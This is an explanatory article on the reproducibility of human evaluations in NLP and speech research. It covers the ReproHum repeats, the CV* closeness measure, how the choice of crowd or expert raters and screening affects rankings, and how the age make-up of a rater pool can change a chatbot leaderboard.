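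These figures measure record-keeping. 71 of the 116 papers dropped out only because no author replied, which doesn't make their rankings wrong. The team then picked six experiments to repeat and found faults in five, which is more worrying for the results themselves. The faults included wrong figures in the published paper, a failed attempt to shuffle the items, and workloads that were reported as equal but differed widely between raters. In one case, researchers had improvised attention checks for some of the raters and barred those who failed from further work, but kept the ratings they had already given. In another, they had combined judgements by choosing a preferred rater instead of averaging.

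ReproHum had planned a controlled experiment in which two laboratories would repeat each evaluation under the original conditions. If the results were close, they would repeat it again with either a different number of raters or a harder or easier task, and finally with both changed. The plan also balanced the raters' training and expertise, which made 18 combinations of features, but the team had only 20 fully documented experiments to fill them. The team also had to choose between copying the original experiments' faults and correcting them, which would make the repeats inexact.

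The team therefore changed to an approach they call "standardise-then-reproduce-twice". They planned to select a somewhat larger set of experiments, correct and standardise each one, have two laboratories run it, and compare the two new runs with each other. Where a detail was missing, the laboratories proposed a solution and the coordinators chose one version for both to use. The later overviews also compare both new runs with the original.

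### Putting a number on closeness

Teams had been reaching different verdicts from similar evidence. Four papers repeated the same study of automatic essay scoring and found similarly large differences, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed. Belz, Popović and Mille (2022), in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, cite this case as a reason for a common measure. For single scores they use the coefficient of variation with corrections for small samples, written CV*. If n runs have mean m and standard deviation s, then

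CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / (c₄(n) × |m|)

A standard deviation from very few values is too low on average, and dividing by c₄(n) corrects for this. For two runs c₄ is 0.798, and the whole formula reduces to

CV* = 99.7 × difference / mean

Raters scored the clarity of football reports written by the PASS program at an average of 5.64 out of 7 in the original study and 6.30 in a repeat. The scale starts at 1, so calculating CV*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples, begins with subtracting 1 from both scores. The results, 4.64 and 5.30, differ by 0.66 and have a mean of 4.97, which gives a CV* of about 13.2. Without the subtraction, CV* would be 11.0, and the same ratings would look more reproducible on a scale numbered 1 to 7 than on one numbered 0 to 6.

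Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. But estimates from only two runs are very imprecise. For the clarity scores, the estimated standard deviation is 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.75 to 3.92, even though a standard deviation can't be negative.

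CV* is also misleading near the bottom of a scale. In one study, two researchers counted the repetitions in texts from six versions of a text generator, and another laboratory counted them again. Three versions had no repetitions in the first count and 9, 10 and 13 in the second. All three get a CV* of 199.4, and so would counts of 0 and 1, because when one count is zero the difference is always twice the mean. The study's average CV* was 149.7, the worst in the series. Yet the two sets of counts had a Pearson correlation of 0.99, and 11 of the 15 pairs of versions kept their order.

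CV* is therefore best read alongside other measures. Besides correlations, *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) uses Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for labels such as error marks. Both measure agreement beyond chance, with all the labels from one run treated as if they came from one rater. Laboratories seldom have the original raw labels needed to calculate them. To compare findings, *QRA++* uses P, the share of system pairs that come out in the same order. Without ties, P equals (Kendall's tau + 1) / 2, so two random rankings score 0.5 on average.

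### Five evaluations that two laboratories repeated

Cases are most informative when two laboratories repeated the same evaluation. Four of the five below come from the 2024 overview, and the paraphrase study comes from Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. Each result gives the average CV* against the original, then the number of system pairs that kept their original order.

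| What raters judged | Raters per repeat | One laboratory | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of DExperts and four rivals | 96 and 90 | Heriot-Watt: 34.6; 2 of 4 | Santiago: 14.6; 2 of 4 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2 | Tilburg: 20.5; 3 of 3 | Groningen: 40.6; 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 | Bielefeld: 52.1; 12 of 21 | Charles University: 70.5; 18 of 21 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | Manchester: 18.5; 3 of 3 | Peking: 32.6; 1 of 3 |
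| Meaning preserved in paraphrases | 120 | Heidelberg: 4.8; 6 of 6 | Illinois Chicago: 5.1; 6 of 6 |

**DExperts** is a method for steering a language model away from toxic text. In the original evaluation, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a prompt and two continuations, one from DExperts and one from another method, and chose the more fluent or called them equal. Three raters judged each of the 960 comparisons. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024) at Heriot-Watt University repeated the evaluation in *ReproHum #0927-03* but could not reproduce the results. Their raters called the two texts equal much less often than the original raters had. The team then tried a broader range of raters, the same raters at different times, and a different definition of fluency. They concluded that the original evaluation had collected too few ratings and that the task was probably ambiguous.

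The Santiago team reached a more cheerful reading. González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-3*, had 90 people on the platform Prolific judge the 960 comparisons and reported better fluency for DExperts. Its share of choices rose against three of the four rivals and stayed the same against GeDi. But the rivals' shares rose in all four comparisons, because these raters also called fewer ties. With the ties removed, DExperts won the following shares of the remaining choices:

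| Opponent | Original | Heriot-Watt | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| DAPT | 43% | 51% | 42% |
| PPLM | 54% | 59% | 54% |
| GeDi | 56% | 56% | 51% |

The original share against DAPT is based on about 440 choices, so its standard error is at least 2.4 points, and larger if raters had consistent tastes. Heriot-Watt's result against DAPT differs substantially from the original, and Santiago's result against GeDi may too. Otherwise, the three studies differ mostly in when raters judged two texts equally fluent. Belz and Thomson took the most frequent answer in each comparison as the finding. In the original study, that answer was "equal" against GPT-2 and DAPT, which is why both repeats upheld only two of the four findings.

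In the evaluation of scientific definitions, laboratories at Tilburg and Groningen both upheld the main conclusion about which systems were more fluent, although every average score fell, by up to 0.8 points. Two raters scored fluency from 1 to 4. The three systems originally averaged 3.71, 3.20 and 2.33, compared with 3.12, 2.57 and 2.28 at Tilburg and 3.02, 2.40 and 1.81 at Groningen. The size of the differences between systems was less stable, with the gap between the lower two falling from 0.87 points in the original to 0.29 at Tilburg.

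For the meeting summaries, CV* and the ranking disagree about which reproduction was closer to the original. Charles University had the worse CV* but a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the original. Its raters gave lower scores to nearly everything but agreed about which summaries were better. Bielefeld's correlation was 0.01. Its four raters gave the reference summaries 2.40 out of 5, placing them third of seven. The other two studies gave them 4.70 and 4.60 and ranked them first. The test included only ten summaries per system.

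In the fact-checking case, both laboratories recalculated the published averages from the original raw responses. Neither could match the published figures, and their results also differed from each other. The ranking that Peking failed to reproduce is therefore based on figures whose origin is uncertain.

The paraphrase study is the clearest success. Raters saw a question and two paraphrases from different models and chose the one closer in meaning. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, collected 600 judgements for each of the six pairs of models. They used Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk, admitted raters from Australia and Canada as well as the United States and Britain, and asked only about meaning, whereas the original also asked about fluency and variety. On a scale from −100 to 100, the four models scored 57, 1, −13 and −45, compared with 58, −6, −12 and −39 in the original. Heidelberg's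 scores were 57, −3, −9 and −46. Most of the gaps between models are much larger than those in the DExperts study. In Arvan and Parde's results, the best model won 78.5% of its comparisons and the worst 27.5%. Only the middle two models were close in the original, where they were six points apart, a difference of three percentage points in the share of wins.

### What goes with a successful repeat

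The 2025 overview brings together 26 evaluations from three years of ReproNLP, a series that its organisers expected to end with that round. Belz and colleagues sorted them by CV* and looked for shared features:

- **More raters.** Of the 14 evaluations with at least seven raters, 13 had a CV* below 23.
- **Fewer possible answers.** Seven of the nine evaluations with a CV* under 11 offered three options or fewer.
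- **Comparison instead of scoring.** Relative judgements averaged 16.4 and direct scores 23.1.
- **Easier tasks.** Evaluations that demanded more thought tended to do worse, and the two worst of all asked raters to count things.

Nobody varied one feature at a time, although ReproHum had first intended to, and the features often occur together. For example, crowdsourced comparisons tend to have many raters and few possible answers. There are also exceptions, such as a study with three raters that had CV* values of 2.8, 7.2 and 9.9 for its three questions.

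Comparisons have an advantage partly because of how they are scored. In the paraphrase study, every win for one model is a loss for another, so the scores always add up to zero and a harsher group of raters can't lower them all. Harsher raters can lower all the scores when they rate each output directly. When five people at the University of Twente rated question-and-answer pairs for children's stories, the average readability scores were 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14, compared with 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 in the original study. The CV* was 25.9, even though the ranking was the same.

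The list is a poor guide to whether rankings will repeat. Only half the findings of the DExperts study held up, although each repeat had about 90 raters making relative judgements with three possible answers. All the findings of the definitions study held up in both repeats, with only two raters using a four-point scale. The size of the gap between systems seems to matter more. Another evaluation on which the laboratories disagreed compared two summarisers, whose average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 in the original. One repeat found 1.27 and 1.33, while the other reversed the order with 1.49 and 1.46. A gap that small needs many more ratings to be reliable, whatever the design of the rating page.

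### Do the failures amount to a crisis?

Belz and colleagues used the phrase "reproducibility crisis" in the subtitle of their 2023 survey. They pointed to the missing information and to the early repeats from the shared tasks, none of which reproduced the original ranking on every question. That is a demanding test for studies with several questions. On individual questions, the rank correlation with the original was positive for 10 of 13, including three where it was perfect.

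The later rounds look better. The 2024 and 2025 overviews contain 22 repeats by ReproHum partner laboratories. Eleven kept the whole order of systems. Together, the 22 repeats upheld 116 of 154 pairwise results, or 75%, compared with about half expected by chance. This counts one evaluation under the stricter of its two scoring rules.

Studies without any mistakes could also produce 75% agreement. If the true gap between two systems is about as large as the standard error of the measured gap, each study has about an 85% chance of putting them in the right order. Two studies agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of cases. A field of small studies comparing similar systems would therefore see this many reversals even if everyone reported everything and made no mistakes. This doesn't prove that sampling explains the failures, because the real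 pairs are a mixture of easy and hard ones. Sampling also affects whether a significant result can be repeated. If a result only just reaches the 5% level, an equally large repeat has about an even chance of reaching it again, even when the original estimate was exactly right.

Sampling could explain why some pairs of laboratories disagreed. Bielefeld and Charles University followed the same agreed protocol, as did Manchester and Peking, but in each pair only one laboratory came close to the original ranking. The written protocol can't explain that difference. Belz and Thomson suggest the choice of raters and the quality of the repeat as possible reasons. With three or four raters, one unusual or careless person could be enough to change the result.

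In 2025 the organisers tried to settle such disagreements by giving the same task to language models. In one study, two people had checked each scientific definition for errors. Both found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions in the original, but in 57%, 51% and 54% in the repeat. The language models' figures were 25%, 35% and 85%, which supports the original order. But language models are another group of raters with their own tendencies, and their results were inconclusive in a study of rewritten sentences, where their scores were closer to those of the repeat but their ranking was slightly closer to that of the original.

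Changes that the repeating laboratories couldn't avoid are a weaker explanation. The repeats took place several years after the original evaluations, and moving from Mechanical Turk to Prolific changed the raters, the entry requirements and the pay. These changes may well have affected how often the DExperts raters called a tie. But two laboratories made the same move when they repeated the paraphrase study, and both got the original ranking, so a new platform doesn't by itself overturn a result when the systems are far apart.

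Errors are harder to rule out. Five of the six experiments were faulty, which is an alarming proportion even in such a small sample, and all six came from authors who had kept their files and were willing to share them. Correcting errors can also introduce new differences. González-Corbelle and colleagues report that in ReproHum's first round, laboratories corrected the same kinds of bug in different ways and got different results. Nobody knows how often such mistakes changed which system was rated better. Finding out would require reanalysing the original ratings, which aren't available for most of these papers.

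## Crowd workers, experts and screening

Some laboratories followed the same protocol but reached different rankings. The ReproNLP organisers named the choice of raters as a possible reason. Rater pools can vary in how carefully people rate and in what they look or listen for, and these two factors affect a ranking in different ways.

Suppose that a share q of the ratings comes from people who ignore the item and give scores that average c, whichever system produced it. Each system's average is then

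observed average = (1 − q) × careful raters' average + q × c

The last term is the same for every system, so it cancels out of any comparison, and each gap shrinks to 1 − q of its true size. If half the ratings are careless, the gaps halve, and a team needs about four times as many ratings to detect them. If careless ratings are spread evenly across systems, the expected order stays the same. Carelessness can then hide a difference and leave the order of close systems to chance, but it can't make the worse system win consistently. If two pools give significant results in opposite directions, their raters are probably judging by different standards.

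### Three speech synthesisers in twelve tests

Chiang and colleagues ran twelve tests with the same 200 clips, which came from FastSpeech2, Tacotron2, a third synthesiser called VITS, and human recordings. Their raters put FastSpeech2 and Tacotron2 in different orders. Each system received 450 ratings in every test. "Approved" workers had completed at least 1,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk, with an approval rate of at least 95%.

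| Raters or instructions | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, anyone | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Approved workers | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| Approved, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Approved, in the US | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| Approved, in the UK | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| Approved, in India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
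| Prolific, in the US | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| University students | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |
| Prolific, minimal instructions | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Prolific, standard instructions | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Prolific, asked about distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Prolific, list of things to consider | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

Each score has a 95% margin of error between 0.07 and 0.12. The margin for the difference between two scores is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so two scores with margins of 0.10 need to be about 0.14 apart for the difference to be statistically significant.

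Most of the changes in rank are smaller than that margin. FastSpeech2 beat Tacotron2 in only two tests, by 0.08 and 0.09. Tacotron2 led by more than the margin in five: the tests with workers who had passed the listening test, workers in the UK, and three of the five Prolific groups. Approved workers had shown no reliable difference between the two systems, so the clear lead for Tacotron2 among screened workers did not overturn an established lead for FastSpeech2.

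Chiang and colleagues also describe VITS as the worst synthesiser in the test whose instructions listed things to consider. In that test, VITS tied with FastSpeech2, scoring 2.95 to 2.96. It trailed Tacotron2 by 0.15, right at the margin, but led Tacotron2 by more than the margin in eight other tests.

The gap between VITS and the human reader is much stronger evidence that the pool matters. Approved workers rated both 3.74, so a researcher who tested only them might conclude that the synthesiser had matched human speech. UK workers rated the human reader 0.54 points higher than VITS, and the first Prolific group rated the human reader a full point higher.

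Mechanical Turk and Prolific gave very different results even when all the raters lived in the United States. The four averages ranged from 3.73 to 3.87 on Mechanical Turk and from 2.81 to 4.12 on Prolific. The formula for careless ratings fits this pattern closely. Mixing 11% of the Prolific averages with 89% of a constant 3.84 reproduces all four Mechanical Turk averages to within 0.03. This fit doesn't prove that nine in ten ratings were careless, because greater tolerance or worse headphones could also narrow the range.

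The country results are harder to interpret. Raters in India scored VITS level with the human reader, and both far ahead of the other two systems. Chiang and colleagues suggest that regional varieties of English, tolerance of unnatural speech and different headphones may all contribute to the differences between countries. The tests screened raters only by their approval record, so national differences in taste can't be separated from differences in how carefully raters worked.

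For each of the last four tests, the team recruited a separate group of nine Americans whose first language was English. The minimal instructions gave one-word labels for the scores, and the standard ones explained each label in terms of naturalness. A third version asked about distortion instead, and the last told raters to consider fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise when judging naturalness. VITS scored 3.98 for distortion and 3.14 for naturalness under the standard instructions, a difference far outside the margin of error. The other two synthesisers' scores hardly changed. The VITS result is unsurprising because a voice can have little distortion and still sound unnatural.

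The drop in VITS's score from 3.40 under the minimal instructions to 2.95 with the list is more puzzling. Raters in the minimal group said afterwards that they had considered mostly the same factors, but they spent 32 minutes on the 200 clips, while the group with the list spent 52 minutes.

Some of these differences may reflect which nine people took part. The first Prolific group and the one with standard instructions took nearly the same test, but only the second required English as a first language. VITS led Tacotron2 by 0.10 in the first group and trailed by 0.09 in the second, and FastSpeech2's scores differed by 0.25 between the two groups. The published margins of error are about what 450 independent ratings would give, so they are probably too narrow for groups of nine.

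Most speech papers don't give enough detail to show which of these conditions applied. Of the 80 Interspeech 2022 papers that Chiang and colleagues surveyed, 62 did not name the recruitment platform, and 68 did not explain how raters were qualified or how invalid answers were handled.

### What screening selects for

Filtering workers by approval record is easy, but it made almost no difference in the speech tests. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, explain why. People who post tasks rarely reject work, so an estimated 95% of workers have approval rates of 98% or more. In their tests with short stories, an average of 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. When they required a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, the share was still 35%. The platform's timer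 overstated working times because workers open several tasks at once. It recorded an average of 360 seconds for one worker whose real median was 13 seconds.

A listening test is much stricter. Chiang and colleagues played 90 approved workers ten pairs of clips, each with one human and one synthetic voice, and asked which sounded more natural. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human voice, and only 29 chose it in at least eight pairs. If everyone had guessed, about five of the 90 (5.5%) would have scored that high.

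This test also favoured workers who thought synthetic speech sounded less natural than human speech. Its synthetic clips came from the three systems that successful workers went on to rate, so anyone who found them as natural as a human voice was likely to fail. This partly explains the large gap between human and synthetic speech in the screened group's ratings. The screening had less influence on the ranking of the synthesisers, although it slightly favoured people who notice FastSpeech2's faults, because FastSpeech2 appeared in four pairs and the other two systems in three each.

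ITU-T P.808, the telecommunications standard for crowdsourced listening tests, concentrates on hearing, equipment and attention. Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, used it in a contest between systems that clean up noisy recordings. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Candidates answered questions about their hearing, transcribed speech in noise, and took a test of whether they could hear differences in audio bandwidth.
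2. They set the volume, transcribed digits that alternated between the left and right ears, and identified the better of two clips that differed by barely noticeable noise.
3. They practised on clips that covered the full range of quality.
4. During the rating, they met "gold" clips of obviously very good or very bad quality, and "trapping" clips in which a voice told them which score to select.
5. The organisers discarded unreliable ratings and sent those clips out again until each had eight valid ratings.

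In the first round, 82.3% of the English results passed the reliability checks, compared with 62.8% of the German, 41.1% of the Chinese and 28.9% of the Japanese. The final Japanese ratings therefore came from a much more heavily filtered pool than the English ones, even though the organisers used the same procedure for both.

Newer studies use similar checks. In *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026), raters had to pass a headphone test again every hour. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) describes sessions of up to 30 comparisons with four attention checks. In each check, one of the voices told the listener to choose it. These checks catch inattentive listeners and don't favour any opinion about the systems.

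Filtering by agreement with other raters is riskier. *TTS-Guard* (2026) excluded anyone whose scores for hidden anchors were more than 1.5 points from the panel's average. This removed two of the 24 candidates, as many as the attention checks did. The filter may have removed careless raters, but it would also remove careful people with unusual standards, making the remaining panel look more unanimous than the population it came from.

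### Professional translators and the crowd

Freitag and colleagues compared four sets of ratings for the same translations from the WMT 2020 contest: WMT's own ratings, scores from 0 to 6 by crowd workers, scores on the same scale by six professional translators, and MQM error marks by six other professionals. The table shows where human translations ranked among ten systems.

| Human translation | WMT | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
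|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English B | 9 (of 9) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

WMT's Chinese–English results ranked a human translation below every machine translation, but both groups of professionals ranked it above them all. The two groups also ranked the rest in almost the same order, so the result is unlikely to have depended on six particular people or on the error-marking method.

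Crowd workers do not explain all of WMT's disagreement with the professionals. WMT's English–German raters were researchers and translators, yet their ranking had a Kendall's tau of only 0.29 with MQM, compared with 0.82 for the crowd workers' scores from 0 to 6. WMT had rated different documents for different systems and kept fewer than one rating for every two segments, whereas the crowd workers had rated every segment for every system. For Chinese–English, WMT used crowd workers but showed them a human reference translation instead of the Chinese source, so a correct translation could lose points for being worded differently from the reference.

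The two sets of 0–6 scores allow a fairer comparison of pools, although the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd only one. For English–German, the crowd's scores spanned 0.46 points, a quarter of the professionals' 1.84, but the two rankings still had a tau of 0.87. For Chinese–English, tau was only about 0.2. The professionals' scores for the eight machine systems in that test were all within 0.14 points of each other, so even mild compression and noise could scramble the order.

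One of the disagreements suggests a difference in taste. English–German P was a paraphrase in which linguists had changed the wording and sentence structure as much as possible. Professionals scored it well above the best machine translation, by 4.32 to 3.95, but crowd workers scored it slightly below two machine translations, by 0.07 and 0.02 points. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations that are easy to check, but a single case with such small margins is weak support for the claim.

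The choice of human ratings also changed which automatic metrics looked best, because researchers judge a metric by how closely its ranking of systems matches a human one. When Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's ratings with MQM, the metrics' average correlation with the human ranking (tau) rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for English–German and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese–English. Nearly all the metrics agreed more closely with MQM than WMT's human ratings did.

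For Chinese–English, switching from WMT's ratings to MQM reversed the conclusion about older metrics. BLEU and similar programs, which mainly count matching words or characters, correlated better than the average metric with WMT's ratings (0.51 against 0.31) but worse with MQM (0.34 against 0.44). However, most of these correlations were not statistically significant because there were so few systems. When the researchers added human translations to the systems, the average tau with MQM fell to 0.12 for English–German and 0.16 for Chinese–English, because the metrics did not reliably rank human translations above machine ones. WMT's ratings had partly concealed this weakness.

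According to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), WMT's organisers have since begun giving priority to professional translators over crowd workers, partly because professionals are better at telling human translations from machine ones.

### Stories, summaries and literary prose

Karpinska and colleagues had crowd workers and English teachers rate short stories using the same rating page. People wrote 200 of the stories and GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the other 200, each in response to a short prompt. The teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.82 out of 5 for relevance to the prompt and GPT-2's 2.54, a gap of 1.28 points. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the human stories on three different days and gave them averages of 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46. A fourth group gave GPT-2's stories 3.44, so the crowd workers' gap was 0.27 or 0.02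 points, depending on the day the human stories were rated. The teachers gave both sets almost the same score for grammar, so someone reading GPT-2's fluent sentences in a hurry could miss its main fault.

Part of the contrast came from the design. The same three teachers scored both sets of stories, so their leniency cancelled out, whereas each group of crowd workers scored only one set. When new workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together, they gave the human stories 3.49 and the GPT-2 stories 2.70, a gap more than half as large as the teachers'. The teachers had also read the human stories a week before the others, which might have affected their scores. That problem did not arise in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), where three other teachers rated the two kinds of story in random order. They still preferred the human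 ones on everything except grammar.

Practice may help too. The teachers told Karpinska and colleagues that they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. Most crowd workers rated only one or two. Ratings for 200 stories cost $187.50 from the teachers, not much more than the $144 they cost on Mechanical Turk.

Crowd workers can also agree with each other but disagree with experts. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings from both groups for news summaries from 16 models. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalysed these ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 among the crowd workers, and between 0.40 and 0.80 among the experts on the three qualities reported. It was never above 0.25 between the two groups. Random clicking would not produce an alpha of about 0.5 among the crowd workers, so carelessness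 alone can't explain their disagreement with the experts.

The examples in Fabbri and colleagues' paper suggest that crowd workers missed errors that experts caught. One summary ends a sentence with "camera camera camera". Experts gave it 1.7 out of 5 for fluency, and crowd workers gave it 2.8. Another summary misrepresents the article. Experts gave it 2.0 for factual consistency, and crowd workers gave it 3.4. Across all five examples, the experts' average scores range from 1.7 to 5.0 and the crowd workers' from 2.8 to 4.4.

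The clearest reversal between expert and general readers comes from literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and language models to imitate 50 well-known authors. The texts were judged blind by 28 people from graduate creative writing programmes and 516 other people with a college education. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the creative writing group preferred the human text for quality and the general readers preferred the AI text. The reported odds ratios imply that the creative writing group chose the AI text about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. Both preferences were statistically significant after the team allowed for dependence among each reader's answers.

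The researchers then fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works. After that, both groups preferred the AI text for quality, the creative writing group in 58% of cases and the general readers in 70%. The groups now agreed because fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés that put off the creative writing group.

The trained readers aren't necessarily right. They had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own, and people from similar programmes may share a taste in prose. The general readers agreed very little among themselves, so their 57% is an average of widely differing opinions. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division in five sets of ratings. Groups made up mostly of lay readers gave more weight to accessibility and linguistic complexity, while groups made up mostly of experts gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and coherence.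 A publisher would therefore need one pool to predict what will sell and another to predict what critics will admire.

### Why three pools agreed about speech codecs

Mechanical Turk workers barely distinguished the three synthesisers, but they ranked codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission, in the same order as experts. Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, compared workers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific with expert listeners at their own company, Cisco. All three pools gave the same ranking of four codecs, and both crowd pools did so again several months later.

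The team also compared average scores for individual clips. The Pearson correlation with the experts' scores was 0.95 in both Prolific tests, and 0.89 and 0.90 in the Mechanical Turk tests. The correlation between a platform's first test and its repeat was 0.98 for Prolific and 0.99 for Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk's scores were highly repeatable, but they matched the experts' less closely than Prolific's did. They were too high in both tests, especially for codecs in the middle of the range, so collecting more ratings from the same platform would not have corrected them. Stable results required about 25 responses per clip on Mechanical Turk and 15 on Prolific, while the expert test used four to six.

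The MUSHRA format gave raters much more help than a MOS test, because they could compare each codec with the original recording instead of deciding what "natural" means. The anchor had the same kind of distortion as the codecs. When the team used a muffled recording as the anchor in a pilot, participants found the codecs harder to judge. Before the real test, each person had up to three attempts at a practice question, with feedback if they failed to put the original at the top and the anchor at the bottom.

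Lechler and colleagues then excluded raters who too often scored the anchor above the original or gave every version the same score. This screening forces agreement about the two ends of the scale, but not about the order of the codecs between them. It works when the differences are audible. If most people couldn't tell a codec from the original, requiring raters to put the original first would exclude honest listeners along with careless ones, and the results would describe only people with unusually sharp hearing.

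More specific questions can bring non-experts closer to experts in text evaluation as well. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested ESA, WMT's hybrid of error marking and scoring, on English–German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. The results were as good as those from MQM, without the need for MQM specialists. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019), crowd workers judged small units of content instead of scoring a whole summary. Their agreement with expert scores rose as they checked more units per topic, up to about 32, and fell by six to eight points when three workers judged each unit instead of five.

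Training and attention don't help raters who lack the information that would reveal an error. In the contest that Sach and colleagues ran, one system often replaced the original speech with clear but wrong sounds. It scored lowest of the 13 systems on an automatic measure of whether the speech sounds had survived, but the screened listeners gave it the highest MOS for English, 3.69, and the second highest across four languages. They heard the cleaned-up clips without the original speech or a transcript. Sach and colleagues recommend using native listeners and reporting an automatic check of the speech sounds alongside the MOS.

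## Age, country, language and individual taste

Careful raters can still want different things from a system, and their disagreement helps show whom each system suits. If tastes differ between groups, the ranking depends on how many raters come from each group.

### How the make-up of a pool decides the winner

Suppose one group of raters prefers system A to system B 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers A 45% of the time. If the first group makes up a share s of the pool, A's share of the votes is

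0.60 × s + 0.45 × (1 − s) = 0.45 + 0.15 × s

A leads only if the first group's share of raters, s, is above one third. If a team draws a quarter of its raters from that group, A will win 48.75% of comparisons and trail B by about 9 points on an arena's scale. With half the raters from that group, A will win 52.5% and lead by about 17 points. With enough votes, both results would be statistically significant, and each would be correct for its pool.

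The last column of the table changes one number. The second group now prefers A 52% of the time instead of 45%.

| First group's share of the pool | A's votes if the second group prefers A 45% of the time | A's votes if the second group prefers A 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.0% | 53.6% |
| One third | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 56.0% |
| 80% | 57.0% | 58.4% |

In the last column, A wins whatever the mix of groups in the pool, and the mix affects only the margin. The mix can change which system wins only if A's win rate is above 50% in some groups and below 50% in others. A significant difference between groups therefore does not by itself show that they would rank the systems differently.

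### HUMAINE: 22 groups and 28 chatbots

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tested this in a project called HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 chatbots. The sample covered 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three political affiliations in the US and five in Britain. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to raters and supplied the participants. Their case against relying on self-selected arena voters also favours their employer's product, but they released the data, so others can check the results.

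Each participant chose a topic and wrote messages that went to two anonymous chatbots at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant named the better chatbot or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, fluidity, trust and safety, and overall. Software picked the pairings with the most uncertain outcomes.

The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model. Each system has a baseline strength θ and a separate adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. For a given rater, u is the sum of the system's three adjustments for that rater's groups, and A's advantage over B is

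η = θ(A) − θ(B) + (u(A) − u(B)) / √3

The chances of the three answers are then

P(A wins) = exp(η) / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = exp(−η) / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators and ν sets how common ties are for that question. The model is Bayesian, which means that it combines the votes with a starting assumption, here that group adjustments are probably small. If age groups differ consistently, the estimated age adjustments grow. If they don't, the estimates shrink towards zero, which reduces the risk of mistaking noise in one group for taste. The result is a range of plausible strengths for each system, with a probability for each possible rank.

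Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best system. Raters' preferences differed most by age. On average, a system's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in Britain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both older groups.

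The average shift of 2.8 places is less important than it sounds, because many of the lower-ranked systems were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny change in votes could move one of them several places. The change of leader among young Americans matters more. *HUMAINE* (2025), an earlier article about the project on the AI platform Hugging Face, covered 27 systems and described the group differences as "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". That description is too strong for the final results. The earlier analysis also found more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political ones, while the later figures show the reverse, so only the effect of age stands out clearly.

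Even the age effect may not be due to taste alone. Participants chose their own topics, and if younger and older people chose different ones, part of the difference between their rankings comes from the topics.

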